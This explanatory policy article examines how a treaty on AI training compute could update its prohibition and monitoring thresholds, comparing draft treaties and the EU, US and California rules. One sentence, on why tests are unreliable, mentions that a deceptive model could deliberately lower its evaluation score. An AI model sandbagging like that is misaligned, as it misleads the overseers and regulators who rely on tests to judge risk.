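# Revising treaty limits on AI training compute without renegotiating the treaty

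## What a compute limit is and why a fixed one weakens

A compute limit is a legal cap on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Several research groups have proposed such a cap as the core of an international treaty on advanced AI, because the most capable systems have so far come from very large training runs, which need hardware that is hard to hide. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit permits more capable systems every year. To keep pace, a treaty needs a way to change the limit, but the ordinary process for amending a treaty is slow.

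As of December 2026 no treaty limiting AI training compute is in force, though drafts and proposals have been published. News from late 2026 does not suggest that one is coming. President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Washington and Beijing have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes the point, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither the channel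 nor the agreement would cap training.

### Counting training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. FLOP is an amount, while FLOP/s is a rate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long training run, less whatever the chips lose by running below their rated speed.

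An inspector can also estimate training compute from the model's design. For a standard language model, engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter for each token of training text (a token is a word or part of one). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers settle both figures before they start because large runs are expensive and they have to budget for them.

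There is still no single standard method for counting training compute. Heim and Koessler do not think the details are critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. Imprecise counting is more acceptable for a reporting requirement than for a ban, where a small difference can decide whether a run was lawful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is therefore more exact. It counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

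The larger disagreement concerns post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In their data it usually added about 1% to the compute of the main run, and downstream developers repeat it so often that measuring every version would be very burdensome. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A treaty that ignored post-training would leave much room for evasion, and Scher and colleagues include it. They also set a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins.

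### Why treaty drafts limit compute

The drafters worry about capability, and Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit it directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing the finished model is too late for their purpose, because by then the dangerous system exists and governments have to control its use as well as its creation. Tests are also unreliable. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, that failing a test does not prove a model lacks the capability, and that a developer, or conceivably a deceptive model, could lower the score on purpose.

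Compute avoids most of these problems. Developers can estimate it in advance, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it from chip use without seeing the model's design or data. Frontier training also takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can find and count them.

The limit on operations and the control of chips work together. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (16 "H100-equivalents") to be in a declared, monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. A group that stayed within the hardware limit would need about two years at that speed to break a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

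Some of the companies that a cap would bind prefer other measures. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for blocking models that pass set capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He preferred this to caps on computing power, but his essay proposes no specific values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, OpenAI proposed common benchmarks based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. These measures track ability more closely than compute does, but they require a model to test and examiners with access to it. A regulator may obtain that access from a company under domestic law far more easily than a state will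 obtain it from a rival.

### Prohibition and monitoring thresholds

A treaty can attach different duties to different amounts of compute. Training runs above a prohibition threshold are banned. Above a lower monitoring threshold, a developer must report the run, obtain approval or accept observation. Scher and colleagues set the prohibition threshold at 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unregulated. The gap follows Heim and Koessler's general principle for regulation that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that the heaviest duties fall on the fewest developers.

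Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed compute limits in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found main thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals include a middle band in which only a joint international laboratory may train models. The thresholds are not all comparable, because some trigger oversight and others trigger something close to a ban. Most are below the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

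Both limits need revision as methods improve, and the lower one helps with revising the higher. By monitoring training runs that fall between the two, the treaty's inspectors learn how much capability developers currently get from a given amount of compute. Scher and colleagues expect this information to be used when the limits are adjusted.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

The main doubt about compute limits is that compute is only indirectly related to how dangerous a model is. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average error in prediction), lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Capabilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capable model does depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. A small model built for biology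 may be more dangerous than a much larger general one. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made this criticism in 2024 and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they argue that a crude measure can still be useful as a first filter. A compute threshold identifies the few models that deserve a closer look and exempts the rest from that scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments are then used to determine what safeguards each identified model needs. If a model turns out to be harmless, its developer can drop the precautions.

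This is a good defence of a monitoring threshold but a weaker defence of a ban, since a banned run never produces a model for anyone to examine. A ban has to be justified by caution instead. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, so it should be low, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Their argument is more persuasive the more likely one thinks catastrophe is. Either way, the loose link between compute and risk is a reason to let officials correct the limit later.

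### How better methods erode the limit

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given quantity of training compute yields. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training procedures and data. The efficiency factor, written g, expresses the pace: it is the number by which the compute needed for a fixed capability is divided each year. If a capability takes C(0) FLOP today, then after t years it takes

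C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Suppose that g is 3, the figure Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study (published estimates vary), and that a treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. A developer would need only about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, and about 1.1 × 10^23 after two, to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. The treaty would still allow runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, which after two years could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^24 at the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. After about 15 months, a run at the treaty limit could match what a run of that size would have achieved when the treaty began.

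The hardware limit weakens at the same rate. After two years of progress, 16 H100s could reach in about 81 days the capability that once took them two years. To give the same assurance, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a ninth of the size, and after a third year the equivalent cluster would be smaller than a single H100. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which in effect tries to keep g low.

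The formula simplifies by treating progress as smooth, but a single invention can bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at g = 3. The formula also assumes a fixed level of capability, not a fixed level of risk. Heim and Koessler therefore treat efficiency gains as an upper bound on how fast a threshold may need to fall, since better defences could make the same capability less dangerous over time. They still want regulators to examine the threshold at least every couple of months.

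### Why an ordinary amendment is too slow

Treaties normally change more slowly than that. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for amending them. The United States signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law. Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, which covers treaties with many parties, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may join the negotiation, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. The old text still governs dealings between those states and the parties that don't accept the amendment.

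If an amendment binds only the states that accept it, the parties to a compute treaty can end up with different limits. Suppose they negotiate a cut from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and one major AI power accepts while another does not. The second may lawfully train with three times as much compute as the first. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others to accept, and the states with the largest AI industries have the most to gain by waiting. A treaty with only two parties avoids this split because nothing changes until both agree, but the cut can still be delayed.

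Much of the delay comes from ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. It usually follows approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a treaty. Many countries must also pass new laws, and an amendment often takes effect only after a set number of parties have accepted it. In December 2012, states adopted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for 2013 to 2020. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. If g stayed at 3 for eight years, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall more than 6,500-fold, and a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take less than a week on a single A100.

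Negotiating a new agreement could be slow. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus and a few military powers refused, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention sets default rules for amending treaties, but they apply only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. States can therefore write a simplified revision procedure into the original text. By ratifying the treaty, they consent in advance to let a revision body, such as a conference of the parties, a council or a technical secretariat, change a particular number, annex or list. The body's decision then binds them without a second round of ratification. Many such procedures let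 a party opt out of a change by objecting within a fixed time. A government that does nothing still comes under the new limit, whereas with an ordinary amendment it would stay under the old one. The drawback is that legislatures have to approve a limit without knowing what the number will be five years later.

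## Deciding which limits a treaty body may change

A treaty with a simplified revision procedure has to list what the revision body may change. The parties can change anything else only by amendment. A short list leaves parts of the treaty to go out of date, but a long one lets the revision body alter terms that some parties would never have ratified.

Three published drafts put this choice into treaty language. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a short text built around a ban on large training runs and a yearly meeting to review it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and would set up a permanent agency with a 15-member council. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a later MIRI draft, which keeps the book draft's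 articles and much of its wording but has a council of two, the United States and China. None of the three has any official standing, and *A Tentative Draft* says its drafters are not well versed in international law.

### What a technical body could change

In both MIRI drafts, a technical body under a Director-General runs the treaty from day to day, and an Executive Council of states supervises that body. The technical body has a role in changing the prohibition and monitoring thresholds, the size of a covered cluster (a set of chips large enough to fall under monitoring), technical definitions, the methods inspectors use to check chips, and the boundaries of restricted research. Scher and colleagues also include a list of approved training techniques among these items. Article XIV of each draft requires an amendment for other matters, including fundamental changes to the purposes of the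 articles. These matters also include voting procedures in the book draft and the governance structure in the later one. The book draft's right to withdraw on 12 months' notice is in the main text, so it too can be changed only by amendment.

This division makes sense because thresholds and definitions become less accurate as technology changes. Officials can check them against measurements, but no measurement can show what a treaty should be for or which states should have a vote. Voting rules also need protection because a council that could rewrite them by simplified revision could remove every other restriction on its power.

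It is harder to decide whether a treaty body may change definitions, because changing a definition can change the limit. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the lower-precision arithmetic that developers now commonly use. If officials decided that two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, a developer could perform 2 × 10^24 16-bit operations under a limit of 10^24. The definition of a covered cluster changed in a similar way between the two MIRI drafts. The earlier definition used only computing speed, but Scher and colleagues added a limit on chip memory, equal to the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread an illegal run over many small clusters. The rule then covered more hardware, although the headline figure stayed at 16 H100-equivalents. If a treaty made thresholds difficult to change but definitions easy to change,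 officials could get around the safeguards on thresholds by changing definitions.

A revision body might also want to stop using compute as the measure. Miotti bases the thresholds on compute only "initially", which leaves room for this. Scholefield and colleagues list other measures researchers have suggested, including the number of parameters, the amount and quality of training data, and expected capabilities. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, would cover models expected to exceed GPT-4, though it concedes that such a rule may be hard to enforce. Another proposal in their review uses qualitative levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. These levels would never need a new number, but what they allow would depend almost entirely on who interprets them. Replacing a figure with a judgement about capability is a much broader power than lowering it, so there is a good case for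 leaving the choice of measure to the parties.

Lowering the limit on cluster size brings more sites and more owners under inspection, so it is more than a numerical adjustment. The drafters already expect to revisit the limit. A note to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes 16 H100-equivalents as twice the size the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues suggest the limit may have to fall to eight. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be harder to find.

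A council could halve the legal limit on cluster size without giving inspectors any better means of finding the clusters newly covered. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably pick out data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But at 16 or eight chips, inspectors would depend mainly on declarations, sales records and informants.

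Slow revision weakens the thresholds but keeps the technique list strict. Under the November draft, a run above the monitoring threshold may use only methods on the list, so declared runs stay with the old methods until the technical body adds new ones. This also shuts out new methods that are harmless or safer.

Officials have the widest discretion over the definition of restricted research. The book draft covers any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models and any research into AI beyond machine learning, and officials in its Research Controls division may modify that definition. Scher and colleagues give their division the same power but confine the article to research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. They exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Only an amendment can change the article's purpose,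 so that purpose limits what officials may add. The drafting is inconsistent, however, because the general lists of articles open to technical change omit Article VIII, on research, while Article VIII itself allows such changes under the same procedure.

Scholefield and colleagues would instead delegate decisions about whether to pause individual projects. The treaty they recommend requires rigorous oversight of development above a compute threshold, and an international network of AI safety institutes may pause a project if the risks are unacceptable. The institutes could respond to a worrying model without changing any numerical limit. But they would oversee only projects above the threshold, so the threshold would still have to fall as training became more efficient.

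### The revision clauses compared

The three drafts differ most over who makes the decision.

| Draft | Who changes the thresholds | Rule for deciding | How amendments take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A yearly conference reviews the prohibition threshold; a future agency would adjust both thresholds | None given | No amendment article |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Technical Secretariat proposes; 15-member Executive Council decides | Consensus, or a majority of members present and voting after 24 hours | All parties accept; or, if the council recommends the change, no party rejects it within 90 days |
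| Scher and colleagues | Coalition Technical Body, under a council of the United States and China | Either council member may veto; the need for prior approval is unclear | The council's members agree |

Article III of Miotti's draft requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the prohibition threshold. It doesn't specify how many parties must agree to a new figure or when the figure takes effect. Article VI would make an international agency responsible for adjusting both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. Until it exists, the default rules of the Vienna Convention would probably govern any change, and a lower limit would bind only the states that accepted it. A cautious state could still set a lower limit for itself, since Article XI allows stricter national rules, but it could not impose that limit on a competitor.

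The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fills that gap. Its council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected with regard to geography, each with one vote. The Technical Secretariat proposes a technical change, and the council seeks consensus for 24 hours, after which a majority of those present and voting can accept the change. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six votes can lower a threshold if only ten members attend and all vote. No permanent member has a veto, so in principle the council could impose a limit on the United States or China against its wishes.

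Amendments are much harder to pass. Any party may propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless at least one party rejects it within 90 days.

The book draft also has a third route, which overlaps with the other two. A conference of all the parties may revise the annexes on the council's recommendation, but the draft does not specify what majority the conference needs. The precise definition of an AI chip is left to an annex, yet the Secretariat and council may also change technical definitions. A new chip definition could therefore go to either 15 states or all of them. Annex A gives details of how the elected council seats are distributed, so the conference might be able to change part of the council's make-up by revising that annex, although changes to voting procedures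 require an amendment. Drafters can prevent both problems by assigning each annex to a particular procedure and keeping institutional rules out of technical annexes.

Both MIRI drafts create another conflict by putting the thresholds in the articles. Article XIV defines an amendment as a revision to the main body and articles, which appears to include the figure of 10^24. Article IV, however, expressly allows the technical body to modify the thresholds. A lawyer would probably give the specific permission priority over the general definition, but a state that disliked a new limit could argue otherwise. Scher and colleagues say they put numbers in the text to make the draft feel concrete, and that a real agreement would plausibly put them elsewhere. They compare this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to agreements between each state and the International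 Atomic Energy Agency. Putting the thresholds in a separate annex would make clear that changing a number is not an amendment.

Under Article XIII of both drafts, the technical body may require tests of models from declared training runs to learn whether thresholds need revising, but nobody is required to act on the results. Even if a test showed that models trained just under the limit had become dangerous, the limit would stay the same until officials proposed a change and the council allowed it.

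### Veto or prior approval in MIRI's later draft

In the book draft, a technical change needs a majority vote of the council. The November draft is less clear about whether a change needs the council's approval first or stands unless a council member vetoes it. Suppose the Director-General announces a routine cut in the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the United States neither approves nor objects. A training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would still be below the limit if the change needs approval first, but illegal if the change stands unless vetoed.

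Several provisions suggest that the cut stands. Article III gives each council member a veto over "decisions" by the technical body, which implies that the body has already made a decision. Under Article IV, the body "may modify" the thresholds, and Article XIV makes its technical changes subject to the council's veto. In their notes, Scher and colleagues praise the arrangement for allowing rapid decisions, subject to a possible veto. Changes from the earlier book draft strengthen this reading. Article XIV used to require a majority vote from the council but now refers to a veto, and the council's job of approving the technical body's recommendations became a power to veto them.

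Other provisions imply that the council must approve changes before they take effect. Article III describes the Director-General as someone who "proposes" changes. It then creates a special power to make urgent changes immediately, which lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. If routine changes already took effect without approval, the urgent power would add little, and an emergency cut would, oddly, expire while a routine one lasted. The commentary on Article XIV supports this reading. Scher and colleagues argue there that the agreement resists pressure to relax thresholds because such changes require consensus in the council.

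One provision might reconcile the two readings by letting the council delegate specific authorities to the technical body, subject to each member's veto. If the United States and China agreed once to delegate threshold changes, later cuts could stand unless one of them objected. Without that delegation, each cut would need their consent. This interpretation fits most of the text, but Article IV does not make the power to modify thresholds depend on an earlier delegation. The wording slightly favours a veto after the fact, while the emergency clause makes more sense if approval comes first.

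Because the United States and China are the only two members, either can stop a change by objecting, whether the treaty is read as requiring prior approval or as allowing a veto. The two readings differ when one government stalls. A prior approval rule then keeps the old limit in place, while under a veto rule the new limit takes effect unless that government openly objects.

The ambiguity about which limit applies could be dangerous in this treaty. Article II presumes that unauthorised AI development in breach of the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII lets parties respond to such development with "Protective Actions", including, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Either of two short rules would remove the ambiguity: a change takes effect a fixed number of days after notice unless a council member objects in writing, or it takes effect only once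 the council has approved it.

Article IV also lowers the risk in practice. Any run above the monitoring threshold needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse, so the developer planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would learn of an objection before starting. Either country could also block runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP one by one, which would have much the same effect as a lower ban.

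Runs below 10^22 FLOP, however, need no approval. Formal revision therefore matters more for the monitoring threshold than for the prohibition threshold. If the efficiency factor g is 3, then after about 4.2 years a run just under 10^22 FLOP could match what a run of 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start. If nobody had lowered the monitoring threshold by then, developers could reach the originally banned level without telling anyone.

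### Amendments on which most parties have no vote

Scher and colleagues give the council control of amendments as well as technical changes. The council must send each proposed amendment to all the parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect when the council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council may ignore. The council may invite selected states to join its debates, but they cannot vote. Every three years it must convene a review conference open to all parties, but the draft gives that conference no power to change the text.

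As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, they could rewrite any article for every other party. If they agreed to expand inspections or change the governance structure, a party such as France or India would be bound without having voted. This reverses the Vienna Convention's default, under which an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. It also removes most of the legal difference between technical changes and amendments, because the same two governments control both. The two procedures would differ mainly in who begins them and whether other parties receive an explanation.

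The drafters accept this for the sake of speed. They argue that the agreement is most responsive when few parties have to consent to a change, and that the two countries would have an outsized say anyway because they lead in AI. They also expect powerful states to join only if it serves their interests, and they leave room for negotiators to add council members. In the book draft, by contrast, states outside the council must accept technical changes they did not vote on, but each can block an amendment. They therefore have a much stronger reason to care whether a change counts as technical, and some may refuse to join MIRI's later version without similar protection.

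### Starting thresholds

The proposals start from very different thresholds. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, four specified a prohibition threshold, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table also includes Miotti's 2023 draft, which they did not compare.

| Proposal | Prohibition threshold (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 | 10^21 |
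| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Anthony Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 | 10^25 |

Andrea Miotti was also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, so he has put his name to limits a thousandfold apart. The plans with higher limits also cap computing speed, so they are not simply more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten record that *A Narrow Path* would prohibit more than 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre more than 10^20. Those rates equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full rated speed. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at the lower rate and about 116 days at the higher one.

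Scher and colleagues start with a low limit because they are uncertain what scale of training is dangerous and want a buffer against better methods. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Arms control treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

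The lower limits have more practical explanations. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were or would be free to download. Governments could not stop people from using those models, so Scher and colleagues set a separate cap on training them further. They set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would be unlikely to cross it by accident and because models trained at that scale had so far seemed harmless.

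If g has stayed at 3, the small gap between the limit and DeepSeek-V3 had closed by August 2026, with no treaty in force. Scher and colleagues warn that models trained at their limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement begins, and they allow for new figures during negotiations. The parties will need to recalculate the numbers in any draft just before signature. If nobody can revise the limits after that, even the wide gap between proposals closes. At g = 3, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would, after about 6.3 years, allow models as capable as those a limit of 10^27 FLOP allows on its first day.

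## How current AI laws let officials change a compute threshold

No treaty body has yet revised a compute limit, but several domestic AI laws contain compute thresholds that need to be kept up to date. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the number. A US executive order gave the Commerce Department a similar role until January 2025, while California and New York leave the decision to their legislatures. These laws impose duties such as reporting and risk management on developers of large models, but none bans a training run, so their thresholds resemble a treaty's monitoring threshold more than its prohibition threshold.

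### The EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Recital 111, this total includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as the main run.

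The Act allows for cases where the presumption is wrong about a particular model. The Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage under the Act than in a treaty that uses the threshold alone to decide which training runs are banned.

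Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change a non-essential part of a law without new legislation. The article mentions developments that might justify a change, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The recital adds that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty. That duty is weak, though, because the Commission decides when a change is necessary and the article sets no date for a review.

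### How Parliament and the Council keep control

*Article 97* of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts named by each member state, then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either institution has three months to object and may extend the period by another three. The new threshold takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

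Silence therefore counts as consent, as it does in a treaty with an opt-out, but an objection by Parliament or the Council stops the change for the whole EU instead of exempting one member. The EU's founding treaties require a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, which takes into account both the number of states and their populations, so no single government can block a change.

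Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time. Under *Chapter XI* of the EU AI Act, the Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. Revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force, so legislators who missed the chance to object to a threshold could stop the Commission from changing it again but would need new legislation to reverse it.

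The objection period is short compared with treaty ratification, but a new threshold can still become outdated during it. At g = 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by about 24% in three months and 42% in six. The Commission could allow for this by setting the threshold for the date it is due to take effect.

### Calls to raise the EU threshold

Most of the recorded pressure on the Commission has been to raise the threshold. In January 2025, France asked it to update the threshold by 2 August that year, when the duties would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). In July, independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also urged a higher threshold (MLex, 2025, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*). France and Germany wanted to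 ease the burden on local companies, and the Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in October 2025, four outside experts recommended raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The study is not the Centre's official position. One of the four, Lennart Heim, had written the earlier paper on compute thresholds with Koessler.

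Their main reason was the number of models the threshold would cover. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they thought 10^25 would also include older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They were very unsure how many models it would cover, and their estimates for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Each assessment would require skilled staff, so a threshold that covered hundreds of models could overwhelm the regulator.

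Erben and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but they treat lowering it as a last resort because a lower number would also cover many older models. They would rather use other regulatory tools as capabilities spread to smaller training runs. They suggest that if efficiency began to improve faster than training runs grew, a lower threshold might need to apply only to models developed after a certain date. A treaty that bans training runs largely avoids this problem, since a new limit would apply only to future runs.

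The more fundamental difference between the two kinds of threshold is their purpose. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models of the day, so its threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. Erben and colleagues estimate that these runs grow four- to fivefold a year. A treaty that caps capability has to lower its limit instead. If both started at 10^25 FLOP, two years of growth at that rate would raise the EU's threshold to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With g at 3, the treaty's limit would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 140 times lower than the EU's. A treaty that copied the phrase "reflect the state of the art" could give its revision body a reason to raise the limit every year.

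Erben and colleagues also considered how to organise revisions. One option is a formula that keeps the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. This would avoid a new decision for each revision, but it would make planning harder for developers, ignore gains in efficiency and give leading companies a reason to disclose their runs strategically. Reviews on a fixed schedule are more predictable, though developers could time their projects around them. The experts leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and also recommended formal reviews twice a year. Each review would look at how many models the threshold covered, how much more capable recent models had become, and the evidence on algorithmic efficiency. They suggested publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds, so that developers would have some warning if the threshold changed during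 a training run, which typically takes two to six months.

### No change by December 2026

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by 9 April the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Parliament and the Council could have changed the number themselves in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law of 8 July that amended other parts of the Act, but Article 51 still gave 10^25 in September. No delegated act changing the figure, and no formal proposal for one, appears to have been published by December 2026.

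The Commission moved much faster on a related number. The Act does not specify how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission gave an indicative figure in guidelines. It proposed 10^22 FLOP in its 2025 consultation, which the banking association AFME accepted as reasonable in its *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules*. The final guidelines, published that July, used 10^23 for models that can generate language, images or video. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models that had used that much compute, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

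The Commission raised a proposed figure tenfold within months, and Parliament and the Council had no formal right to object. It can change guidelines this quickly because they only explain how it interprets the law. Courts may disagree with that interpretation, so guidelines would be a poor place for a treaty's prohibition threshold, which needs a clear legal basis. An annex to the guidelines also addresses how developers should count training compute (European Commission, 2025). Changing these counting rules can move a model above or below 10^25 FLOP without amending Article 51.

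### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

These figures were provisional. The order told the secretary of commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. The secretary could raise or lower a threshold without approval from Congress. The Commerce Department already had experience revising the technical parameters in export controls on chips.

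In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure for models but raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. Biden had created the power by executive order, so Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

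### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires developers of models above that figure to publish information about the models and report serious safety incidents, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, which decides whether to adopt them.

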